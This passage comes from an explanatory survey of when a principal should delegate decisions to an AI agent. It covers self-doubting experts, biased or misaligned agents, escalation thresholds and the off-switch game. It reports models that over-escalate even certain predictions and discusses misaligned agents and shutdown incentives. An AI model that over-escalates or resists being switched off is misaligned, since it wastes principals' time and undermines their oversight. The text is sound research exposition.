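For the lopsided expert, the only weights that satisfy the equations are 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6, so the condition fails because the last weight is negative. The odds that each version gives to version 1 against version 3 show why. Version 1 puts them at 2 to 1, and version 3 puts them at 1 to 2. If version 2 learned that it was version 2, it would rule out versions 1 and 3, so its opinion would not affect the odds in an average. Any average of these three opinions therefore gives odds between 2 to 1 and 1 to 2. The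 balanced expert's version 2 gives 5 to 3, which is within the range. The lopsided expert's version 2 gives 3 to 1, which is outside the range because it favours version 1 over version 3 more strongly than version 1 does.

This excess leads to a loss on some gambles. Suppose the agent can either leave a database alone, which is worth 0, or start a migration that gains 5 if version 1 is running, loses 1 if version 2 is running and loses 10 if version 3 is running. Version 1 expects to lose 0.25 on the migration and version 3 expects to lose 4, so both leave the database alone. The balanced expert's version 2 expects to lose about 0.81 and also leaves it alone, but the lopsided expert's version 2 expects to gain 0.125 and starts the migration. The lopsided expert therefore starts the migration only when version 2 is running, and loses 1.

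A principal with even credences expects to lose 1/3 by delegating this decision to the lopsided expert, whereas she would get 0 by refusing the migration herself. She expects a loss from delegating whenever she gives version 2 any chance of running. The expert's credences are only one sixteenth away from acceptable ones, but her expected loss can still be large if nobody limits the stakes. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, version 2's expected gain would be 125 and the principal's expected loss would be 333.

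Every failure of the condition on the expert's side has this form. If a candidate's credences are not a weighted average of its informed credences and its rivals', it would accept some gamble that every rival it considers possible would refuse, and that it would refuse too if it learned that it was the expert. The agent then takes the gamble in exactly the cases where it shouldn't.

To prove that the condition is also sufficient, suppose the principal expects some option to do better than delegation. Her credences are an average of the candidates', so at least one candidate must expect the same, and must expect its own preferred option to do at least as well. The candidate that expects the largest such gain over delegation would expect no gain if it learned that it was the expert, because delegation would then deliver its preferred option. Its rivals expect no more than the largest gain from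 that option. If the candidate were modestly informed, its expected gain would be an average of zero and the rivals' figures. Leaving ties aside, that average is below the largest gain, so the candidate can't be modestly informed.

### Which doubts pass

The condition is easiest to apply to disagreement. Suppose two agents analyse the same deletion, and the expert is whichever of them reasoned correctly. The first agent's analysis supports a 90% chance that the deletion is safe, and the second's supports 30%. They learn that they disagree, and neither is sure whose reasoning is wrong. Dorst and colleagues suggest thinking of each agent's informed credence as its initial hunch, 90% for the first and 30% for the second, and of its actual credence as how confident it is after allowing for its doubts.

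The agents may ignore the disagreement and stay at 90% and 30%. Some philosophers think whoever reasoned correctly should do this. The agents may also meet at 60%, as philosophers called conciliationists recommend. (They are then no longer modest in the technical sense, since both know the expert's credences, whoever the expert is.) They may also settle on intermediate credences. If each agent gives equal weight to its own hunch and the other's final opinion, they end up at 70% and 50%, because 70 is halfway between 90 and 50, and 50 is halfway between 30 and 70.

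But suppose both agents are too humble, so that the first drops to 40% and the second rises to 80%. New Reflection allows this because it requires only an average of informed opinions, and both figures lie between the two hunches. Adam Elga's principle for deferring to an ideally rational thinker who may doubt her own rationality has the same form, so it allows this too. The modestly informed condition rules it out, because 40% isn't between the first agent's hunch of 90% and the second agent's final opinion of 80%. The agents have moved past each other, which produces another anti-expert. Doubt also fails if it leads to an opinion that nobody's reasons support, for instance if the first agent doubts itself so much that it drops to 10%.

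The candidates can't all base their opinions wholly on one another's, either. Dorst and colleagues prove that, in any group of modestly informed candidates who give weight only to members of the group, at least one gives some weight to its own informed view.

Total trust also limits how an expert can combine certainty with doubt. If the expert is certain of something, it must also be certain that the expert is certain of it. A coding agent breaks this rule if it is certain that a deletion is safe but suspects that the expert might leave some chance of a fault. If the agent gave any weight to that possibility, its own credence should have included some of the same doubt.

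### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Philosophers who write about higher-order evidence ask how much doubt is reasonable, which is a harder question than whether an expert's doubts fit together. Sherrilyn Roush's entry on self-doubt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has diagnosed an embolism and then realises that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should presumably become less confident, but the modestly informed condition doesn't determine by how much, because it allows any weight on her own informed opinion.

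How self-doubt should change a reasoner's confidence remains open, as a case from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz shows. Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence to opposite conclusions, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right only 60% of the time. On one view, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion. Sliwa and Horowitz object that this treats good and bad reasoning alike. They hold that both should be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, which the evidence supports. Roush replies that Ana cannot follow this advice, since she doesn't know that her reasoning went wrong.

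If we consider only Anton's conclusion, the modestly informed condition is compatible with both views. Suppose Anton's initial hunch was 95% and Ana's was 5%. If they end up at 60% and 40%, each is between their own hunch and the other's final opinion. If both end up at 60%, they agree. So an expert can meet the condition and still respond to evidence about its reasoning in a way that many philosophers would criticise.

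Results by Roy Sorensen, and by Andy Egan and Adam Elga, limit what an AI can coherently say about its own reliability. Suppose an agent is more than 99% sure that a deletion is safe, and knows that it is this sure. It can't coherently add that there is a 5% chance that it is highly confident and wrong, because that would imply at least a 5% chance that the deletion is unsafe. So an agent can't become suitably modest by adding a general disclaimer to a high confidence. Either the doubt has to lower its confidence, or the agent has to be unsure what its own credences are. An AI system could well be unsure of its credences, as was the coding agent that didn't know which version it was.

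Roush matches confidence to reliability using a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability of being right at each level of confidence. The curve can justify raising confidence as well as lowering it. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time when they are 70% confident should raise their confidence to 90%.

After this correction, the modestly informed condition has to be applied to credences that already take the record of similar arguments into account. Otherwise, the correction can seem to conflict with the condition. In the earlier example, it lowered the coding agent's confidence from 95% to about 67%. If every rival version is at least 80% confident, the corrected figure is below both the agent's original confidence and every rival's. But even if the agent learned that it was the expert, it would still know how often such arguments fail, so its informed credence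 should also fall to about 67%, and the condition can still hold.

Self-doubt can also extend to the principles that recommend it. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, describes a philosophy student, Armod, who is 95% confident of a disputed claim when he considers only the arguments. He lowers his confidence to 75% because many experts disagree. Some senior students then persuade him that rational people ignore their own fallibility. He stays at 75% but now thinks that level of confidence is irrational, a state philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

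One defence of such a state is that Armod can expect his 75% to be more accurate than the 95% he considers rational. Christensen once held a view of this kind but now argues that the defence doesn't always work. Philosophers dispute how to measure a credence's accuracy, and Armod may reasonably defer to the senior students about that too. Suppose they convince him to measure it by the plain distance between the credence and the truth. Given his credence of 0.75, the expected distance is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 if he stays at 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275 if he moves to 0.95, so he should expect 95% to be more accurate. Christensen concludes that 75% is still the rational response to the evidence, and that Armod doesn't need any view about accuracy to justify it.

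This doesn't contradict the theorem linking trust to accuracy, because that theorem covers only proper scores and plain distance isn't one. But it means that an agent's opinion about the accuracy of its credences is a poor guide to whether they deserve trust. Its decisions are a better guide. If a ticket costs 0.85 and pays 1 if the disputed claim is true, Armod refuses it at his actual confidence of 75% but would buy it at 95%. At 75%, he expects to lose 0.10 on average by buying it, whichever measure of accuracy he accepts.

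Christensen contrasts Armod with Stu, who makes a calculation and then learns that he is short of oxygen. If Stu agrees that his reasoning is probably impaired but stays just as confident, he is irrational, because people short of oxygen often become confident of wrong answers. So when an AI says that its confidence is unjustified, the statement is ambiguous. The AI should change its confidence if it means that answers reached this way are often wrong, but its confidence may be fine if it has only been persuaded of a different theory of rationality.

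### What one would have to learn from an AI

Dorst and colleagues don't discuss how to test an AI system against their condition, so any account of what such a test would require is an inference from the theorem.

Checking whether an AI's self-doubt makes delegation safe would require more than a confidence figure. Suppose someone asks the balanced and lopsided experts which version is running and how sure they are. In every case, both experts name the right version with 50% confidence, so any calibration or discrimination score based on these answers is the same for both. They differ in how version 2 divides the other 50% between versions 1 and 3, which the answers don't show.

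Asking more yes-or-no questions may not reveal the fault. A principal with even credences can safely let either expert decide any bet on a single yes-or-no question about which version is running. If she learns, for instance, that the lopsided expert's credence in version 1 is at least 3/8, she can rule out version 3, and her own credence in version 1 rises to 1/2. The lopsided expert is dangerous only when a decision has different payoffs in all three cases, as the migration does.

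A full check would need every candidate's credences over all the outcomes that affect the payoffs. That means six independent numbers for three candidates and three outcomes, and ninety for ten candidates and ten outcomes. The tester would also need each candidate's informed credences. With these, a computer can easily check whether suitable weights exist.

Getting the numbers is the hard part. If a supplier has three versions, a tester can run each separately. With a single AI system, it is less clear what the candidates are. They might be the credences it has under different wordings of a request, on repeated runs, or after different training. The choice affects the result, because a candidate that fails against a few rivals may pass when the tester adds another to which it gives significant weight. The credences the system reports must also match those it acts on, and experiments are needed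 to show whether AI systems can accurately report even their chance of success.

Even one extra question could help identify the source of an agent's doubt, though. Suppose an agent says a deletion is 60% likely to be safe. A tester could ask how likely it would be if the agent knew its own analysis was the one to rely on. If the answer is 95%, most of the doubt concerns the agent's reasoning, and a second opinion is worth having. If the answer is still 60%, the agent probably lacks a fact about the deletion.

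A tester can also search directly for harmful gambles by offering the same action to all the versions and looking for cases where only one accepts. She would then tell that version that it is the one running and offer the action again. If it now refuses, she has found the pattern that makes the lopsided expert unsafe. Finding one such case would show that the condition fails, but finding none among a thousand actions wouldn't prove that it holds, since the theorem covers every possible action.

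A principal who delegates only a narrow kind of decision needs much less. For merging code with the original payoffs, the principal needs to know whether at least 86.7% of the changes the agent would merge are sound, and whether at most 86.7% of the changes it would send to review are sound. The principal can settle both points from a good record of past changes, without asking how the agent views itself. But that record gives the principal no reason to let the same agent decide on a database migration.

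## Delegating when values differ or the AI can do more than the person

So far the agent has shared the principal's payoffs and chosen from the options she would have had herself. In practice both assumptions often fail. A financial adviser may want fees that the client would rather not pay, and a coding agent may be able to run database migrations that its principal couldn't attempt. Herrmann and colleagues extend the theory to these cases. They judge an agent by its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its goals match the principal's) and its reach (the range of actions and situations open to it). The principal may be unsure about all three.

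Delegation can be universal, which lets the agent take any decision, or context-specific, which covers only a certain class of decisions. Universal delegation requires almost complete agreement between principal and agent, but context-specific delegation can be worthwhile even when their values differ a good deal.

### Letting the agent decide everything

Suppose the principal learns exactly what the agent believes and values. According to the main theorem in the paper, she values the agent for every decision if and only if she would then agree with its preferences. Write C for the fact that the agent has beliefs P and values V, and u for the principal's own values. For any two acts a and b, the condition is

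if Eπ[u(a) | C] > Eπ[u(b) | C], then E_P[V(a)] > E_P[V(b)].

The condition also restricts beliefs. If the agent thinks one event is more probable than another, the principal must consider the first at least as probable as the second once she learns C.

To see why, suppose that the principal would prefer a on learning C, but the agent would choose b. We can construct two acts that have the same result if C is false. If C is true, one does a and the other does b. When C is true, the agent is certain of it, so it picks the act that does b. The principal expects a to be better in that case, and the choice makes no difference when C is false, so she should pick the act that does a herself instead of delegating. The proof therefore requires the set of possible acts to include such pairs. It also assumes that an indifferent agent might choose either option.

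The theorem doesn't measure how much a disagreement harms the person who delegates. Suppose the coding agent values every merge 1 unit more than the maintainer does. With the original payoffs, it merges when its confidence is above 0.833 instead of 0.867, so universal delegation fails. But the extra unit only changes decisions in which the agent expects the two options to differ by less than 1 unit in value to the maintainer. If its credences are sound, she loses less than 1 unit per decision on average from the disagreement, and she might accept that to save time.

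A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, which Herrmann and colleagues call clarity. A self-doubting AI may not meet this condition. For example, when merging a broken change loses 100, version A of the trustworthy two-version agent sends the change to review. A principal who learned that version A was running would be certain that the change was sound, and would merge it. She disagrees with the agent's preference but still values the agent, because it meets the condition of total trust. The theorem's condition is therefore too strict for agents that doubt themselves. Total trust allows for self-doubt when the agent shares the principal's values, but neither result covers a self-doubting agent whose values differ from the principal's.

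### Scoring a class of decisions

People usually delegate before they know which decisions will come up, so the principal needs to average over the ones she expects. Herrmann and colleagues do this for gambles that the agent can only accept or refuse. They adapt a scoring method from Konek's *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (2023). The agent's loss is the average amount it loses by accepting bad gambles plus the average amount it misses by refusing good ones.

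If the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's loss is no higher than her own. This is the same as comparing expected payoffs, because the loss is the total available from good gambles minus what the decision-maker earns.

An agent that can do more than the principal faces different gambles, so the total available changes too. Herrmann and colleagues therefore subtract what is won on good gambles accepted, and recommend delegating if the agent's net score is no higher than the principal's. But the net score equals the winnings missed minus the expected payoff, so it can favour the wrong choice. Suppose an agent earns 2 per decision and misses another 2, while the principal would earn 1 and miss nothing. The agent scores 0 and the principal scores −1. By this rule the principal should keep the decisions, although she would earn twice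 as much by delegating. Comparing expected payoffs directly is safer.

### An expert with a bias

In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box or leave it closed. The box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it closed gives her 0. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so she always opens it if she decides alone. Bob can first look into another box, which shows him one of the values that hers doesn't contain. But his payoff from opening her box is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal probability, and she doesn't know which.

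| Value Bob sees elsewhere | Alice's average payoff if he opens | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | opens | leaves it closed |
| 8 | −1 | opens | leaves it closed |

The box can contain any of three values, Bob can see either of the other two, and he can have either of two biases, which gives twelve equally likely cases. He opens the box in eight of them. Alice then gets −5 twice, 3 three times and 8 three times, for a total of 23. Delegating is therefore worth 23/12, or about 1.92, and she should keep the decision. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion but overstate the margin, because they give Bob's total gain as 32/12 when the outcomes in their table add up to 43/12.

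Without a bias, Bob would open the box unless he saw the 8, and delegating to him would be worth 7/3. His information is worth 1/3 to Alice, but either bias would waste it. With a bias of +4, he always opens the box, as she would have done anyway. With a bias of −3, he opens it only when he knows the −5 is elsewhere, which is worth 11/6 to her. If he truthfully told her what he saw, she could earn 7/3 by deciding herself, so she should use him as an adviser.

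A smaller bias, anywhere between −1.5 and +1, would do no harm here. It wouldn't change the sign of any of Bob's three estimates, so he would make the same choices as an unbiased expert. Whether misalignment matters therefore depends on both its size and how close the decisions are.

### What a misaligned expert is worth

In another example, Alice's box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. Opening it loses 12.50 dollars on average, so on her own she leaves it closed and gets 0. Bob again sees the value in another box, but he cares about the square root of the amount, so a gain of 225 counts as 15 for him and a loss of 400 counts as −20.

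| Value Bob sees elsewhere | Alice's average payoff if he opens | Bob's estimate | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 116.7 | 10 | opens |
| 25 | −25 | 1.7 | opens |
| 100 | −50 | 0 | indifferent |
| 225 | −91.7 | −1.7 | leaves it closed |

Bob is equally likely to see each value. If he leaves the box closed when indifferent, delegating is worth (116.7 − 25)/4, or about 22.9. If he opens it when indifferent, delegating is worth only 10.4.

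Bob charges a fixed fee of 50. Alice would lose about 27 on average by letting him decide, so she should keep the decision and leave the box closed. Even if he charged only when he opened the box, she would lose about 2 on average.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate. Their mistake comes from how they calculate the net score. In this example they also count refusing a bad box as a gain, which isn't part of their formal definition. If Bob charges 50 whenever he opens the box, the fee makes opening worse but makes each refusal look better. Since he opens the box in exactly half of the cases, these effects cancel, and he scores −700/12 with or without the fee.

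They also credit Bob's aversion to risk with protecting Alice from the loss of 400. But taking square roots shrinks large losses as well as large gains. When Bob sees the 25, he opens the box even though Alice expects to lose 25 if he does. An expert who valued money as she does would leave it closed, and would be worth about 29.2 to her. So the difference in values costs her about 6, and Bob is useful because of his information.

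The example still supports the paper's broader claim that a misaligned agent can be worth using. Alice should hire Bob for 10 or 20 but not for 50.

### When the agent can do more

Herrmann and colleagues isolate the effect of reach by giving Alice and Bob the same beliefs and values but access to different boxes. Alice can reach three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one closed, so she earns an average of 0.67 per decision if each box is equally likely to come up. Bob can reach the same three boxes and two more, with average contents of 2.5 and 5, so he earns an average of 1.90.

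Alice should therefore delegate for any fee below 1.23 per decision. The difference between their net scores is larger, at 1.46. If she used that difference as her limit, she might agree to a fee of 1.40, which would leave her with 0.50 per decision instead of the 0.67 she would get without delegating.

In principle, having better options than the person can compensate for any degree of misalignment. Even an agent that tried to minimise Alice's payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best. But an agent that can do more can usually do more damage. Suppose a coding agent has an average payoff of 3 per code change. Its principal then lets it migrate databases too, and one decision in a hundred is now a migration, with an average payoff of −400. The agent's overall average falls from 3 to about −1, although its work on code is as good as before.

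Delegating can also change which problems arise, as when a seller adjusts prices to an AI buyer's confidence. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of high-stakes automated negotiations and point out that even a principal who values an agent should keep the decision if delegating leads to sufficiently worse problems.

Reach is often easier to control than values. The principal in the migration example can withdraw one permission and keep the agent's work on code. (Economists have studied how to limit an agent that may be hostile. *Friend or Foe* (2025), for instance, considers an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned.)

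### Learning by trial

If the principal can't work out how well an agent will decide, she could delegate some decisions and observe the results. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player learns which machine pays best by playing them. In each round, the principal either decides herself or delegates, and then observes the payoff. They simulated a standard method that scores each option by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often that option has been tried, then chooses the option with the highest score. It reliably settled on the better option as long as the payoffs didn't vary much.

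When payoffs vary a lot, learning is slow. In the example with the biased expert, the average payoff from deciding alone is 1/12 higher than from delegating, while individual payoffs typically differ from their average by about 5. Alice would need roughly 27,000 trials of each option to distinguish that difference from chance. But choosing wrongly matters little, since it lowers her average payoff by only 1/12 per round.

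Rare disasters are a much bigger problem. Suppose an agent gains 1 on most decisions, but one time in a thousand it destroys data, for a loss of 5,000. Delegating to it loses about 4 per decision on average, yet after 200 decisions there is still an 82% chance that its record is perfect. The principal would need about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster, and she should expect three by then. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high.

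Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning methods with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. They study a learner that can ask a human mentor what to do. In general, a learner that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the learner can ask less and less often and still end up nearly as safe as the mentor.

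An agent without a mentor has to be more cautious. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models an agent that can either do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or act, for a payoff of at most 1 but with no lower limit. Acting is beneficial in the most familiar situation, and may become more harmful as situations become less familiar. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best choices. In the paper's method, the agent acts only within a limited distance of what is familiar. If every situation is very unfamiliar, however, it can't explore safely and should always do nothing. A principal could similarly start by delegating decisions close to ones the agent has already handled well, and extend its authority from there.

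Near misses can give some warning of disasters that haven't happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. An error that large can still decide whether to delegate. If the agent destroyed data one time in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, delegating would gain about 0.5 per decision instead of losing 4. The forecasts also depend on queries in use resembling those in the test.

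### Do AI systems maximise expected utility?

All these theorems assume that the agent maximises expected value. One reason to expect capable AI systems to do so is that any agent that doesn't is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that this argument is weaker than many people have presumed. It cites a decision rule that protects an agent from money pumps even if, for some pairs of options, the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

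Experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models have consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 models on choices between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes showed circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes. But when asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option they ranked highest only a little over 60% of the time.

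Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks. The models consistently preferred investments that were better on both counts, and circular choices were rare. However, adding a third, clearly inferior investment changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. All twelve were averse to risk, but the most cautious was nearly four times as averse as the least. The fitted estimates imply that, given a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%, Alibaba's Qwen 3 would favour the higher return and Mistral's Ministral 3 the safer option. A principal whose model has a different attitude to risk can correct this to some extent, since Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to adopt a chosen attitude.

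Other studies find less consistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven openly available models with at most 35 billion parameters. Even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed, the models' circular choices were too systematic to be random noise around a single ranking. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models made moral choices in 60 sets of cases. Their choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the sets, but decisively in only 8.

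An AI's consistent ranking of outcomes may also have little influence on how well it does a job. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated the preferences of seven models well enough to predict about 94% of their other choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred their work 77% of the time. So a principal who knows which outcomes an AI would choose from a list still doesn't know how well it will do a job.

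These inconsistencies are a greater problem for universal delegation than for context-specific delegation, because the universal theorem requires one set of values that explains all the agent's choices. For context-specific delegation, Alice can calculate what Bob is worth from what he does in each case, without knowing his reasons. A principal can estimate this for an AI system by observing it on the kind of decision she plans to delegate. But because small changes to the options can change a model's choices, she should present the trial decisions exactly as they will appear in use.

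An AI that draws on several rankings resembles Bob with his two possible biases, except that its bias may change from one decision to the next. If the AI also can't tell which ranking it will act on, it lacks clarity about its values as well as its beliefs.

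## When an uncertain AI should ask a person first

An agent can get information by asking a person, and decision theorists have worked out what information is worth to someone making a decision.

### The value of free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the result in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

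Suppose an agent can choose an option f now, or first learn which result E a test gives and then choose. With p(E) as the probability of each result, the theorem states that

Σ p(E) · max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f],

where each maximum is over the available options. To prove it, take the option that looks best now. Its expected value today is the average of its expected values after each result. After any result the agent can still choose that option, so the best choice at that point is worth at least as much. The information has a positive value only if some result would change the choice.

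For example, the coding agent that is 80% sure of a change sends it to the reviewer, for an expected value of 4. Suppose the agent can first run a test that all sound changes pass but only half of broken changes pass. The change has a 0.9 probability of passing. If the change passes, the agent's confidence rises to about 0.889, above the threshold of 0.867, so the agent merges it, for an expected value of 5.56. If the change fails, it is certainly broken and goes to the reviewer, for an expected value of −4. The average is 4.6, which is 0.6 more than without the test, so the agent should run the test if doing so uses up less than 0.6 in value.

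*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) lists the theorem's assumptions. Learning must change only the agent's credences, not its options or payoffs. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by conditionalisation, the standard rule of moving from p(q) to p(q | E) on learning E. The theorem can also fail if the agent's choice is correlated with the state of the world. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* says that the conclusion is "clearly false" without such presuppositions. For instance, a contestant who will be disqualified for seeing the answers does better not to look.

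### The threshold for acting alone

A person's attention isn't free. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the confidence an agent needs before it should act without asking. Suppose a mistake costs L, a review costs c, and the reviewer is always right. An agent with confidence p expects to lose (1 − p)L by acting and c by asking, so it should act only if

p > 1 − c/L.

If a mistake counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 2, the agent should act alone only above 98% confidence. At 97%, acting alone loses 3 on average, so the review is the better choice. The threshold of 0.867 for merging code came from the same kind of comparison.

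If a mistake costs 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 99.8%. *Removable Defects* (2026) therefore treats the threshold as an economic quantity and calls a system badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that any constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected loss. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by five percentage points starts acting when its true chance is 93%, where it loses 7 on average instead of 2. An agent that understates its chance by five points never reaches the 98% threshold, so it always asks, which wastes at most 2 per case. With losses like these, a principal should prefer an agent that errs towards too little confidence.

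Engineers know the rule as the reject option. C. K. Chow derived it for pattern-recognition machines, in work that includes *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two labels. If rejecting a case is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should choose the first label when its probability is above 0.8, choose the second when it is below 0.2, and otherwise reject the case. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same choice, so an agent's confidence has to be accurate only near a threshold.

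*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes two options for when nobody can quantify the harm of a mistake. The principal can set the highest error rate she will tolerate on the cases the machine handles and let it handle as many as possible within that limit, or she can set the share of cases it must handle and minimise the errors among them.

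Language models don't share a default threshold for escalating decisions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time was 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and above 100% for two other models, which means those two would usually escalate even a prediction that was certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

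A principal can correct this to some extent by stating the costs. When GPT-5-mini was told that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, it chose correctly in 75.8% of cases instead of 64.7%. Adding more reasoning raised this to 87.1%. The researchers then trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected cost explicitly, and it chose correctly almost every time. But when they stopped supplying the accuracy figure, the model invented one that was usually too high. It then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the same cost ratio. The difficult part is therefore getting a sound value of p, since the arithmetic is easy to teach.

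### Deferring to a reviewer who makes mistakes

Chow's rule is a special case of a wider problem called learning to defer, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains. It is the case in which the expert is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability h, asking costs c + (1 − h)L, and the agent should act when

p > h − c/L.

With the same costs as before and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 98% to 93%.

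The value of h can also vary by case. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of each of two changes. The reviewer is right about 99% of changes like the first, which concerns code she wrote, and 80% of changes like the second, which concerns a library she has never used. The thresholds are 97% and 78%, so the agent should ask about the first change and act on the second. A single confidence threshold would treat both changes the same way, because the agent is equally sure of them.

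Systems that learn to defer estimate whether the person is more likely to be right than the machine. Ruggieri and Pugnana report a proof that the best policy is to defer when this comparison passes a threshold. The same research found that a model trained to do well on every case may not work best with a person, since it uses some of its capacity on cases the person will handle anyway. The main practical difficulty is that the method needs the person's decisions on comparable cases, and usually only a small sample exists.

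Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that what matters partway through a task with many steps is whether stepping in now would change the outcome, which can't be determined from the probability of failure. An agent has little reason to call someone if the task is likely to fail whoever takes over.

### Which question to ask, and when

An agent that asks a person to approve its plan may learn less than one that asks a well-chosen question. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that choose questions using the reasoning behind Good's theorem. The agent assigns probabilities to what the user might want, imagines each possible answer to a question, and calculates how much that answer would improve its decision. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the burden on the user, and acts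 when no question is worth the burden.

One test of this method used a guessing task in which identifying an animal was worth 1 and diagnosing a patient's illness was worth 10. When each question carried a penalty of 0.01, the agent using the method scored 14.14. An agent that asked questions until its confidence reached the best fixed threshold scored 11.49, because a fixed threshold ignores the difference in stakes. The new method did at least as well as the best tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relies on the model's predictions of the user's answers, so if the model is wrong about the user, the agent may also misjudge which questions are worth asking.

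The timing of a handover also matters. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an agent that can hand over to a person at any step of a task. Handing over early avoids further work, but carrying on lets the agent learn whether it is likely to succeed. The best threshold for handing over can therefore rise or fall during a task. In one simulation, it was close to 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20% near step 37, and rose to 30% two steps later.

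*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can search old records for a missing detail, ask a person for it, or get on with other parts of the job. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the detail, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, but after two failures the next has only a 10% chance, so asking becomes more attractive. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking straight away, because the person can answer while it works, though that person may have several agents to look after.

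But every question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks questions by considering each agent's situation separately is always optimal. In simulations, their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another, led to losses 18% to 31% lower on average than three standard rules. The loss from asking for a review therefore depends on the queue. If a busy afternoon raises it from 2 to 10, an agent that would lose 100 by making a mistake should act without asking once it is 90% confident, instead of 98%.

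### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines whether an agent that is unsure what a person wants would let her stop it before it acts. In the paper's model, a robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is unsure how much utility, U, an action would give her. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

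If the person is rational, she allows the action only when U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as large as both the average of U and 0. So the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. Her decision gives the robot free information, as in Good's theorem. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the robot's best alternative.

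Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, illustrates this with an assistant, Rob, that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her payoff is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose Rob thinks the range is −10 to 90 instead. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the benefit of asking is only 0.5.

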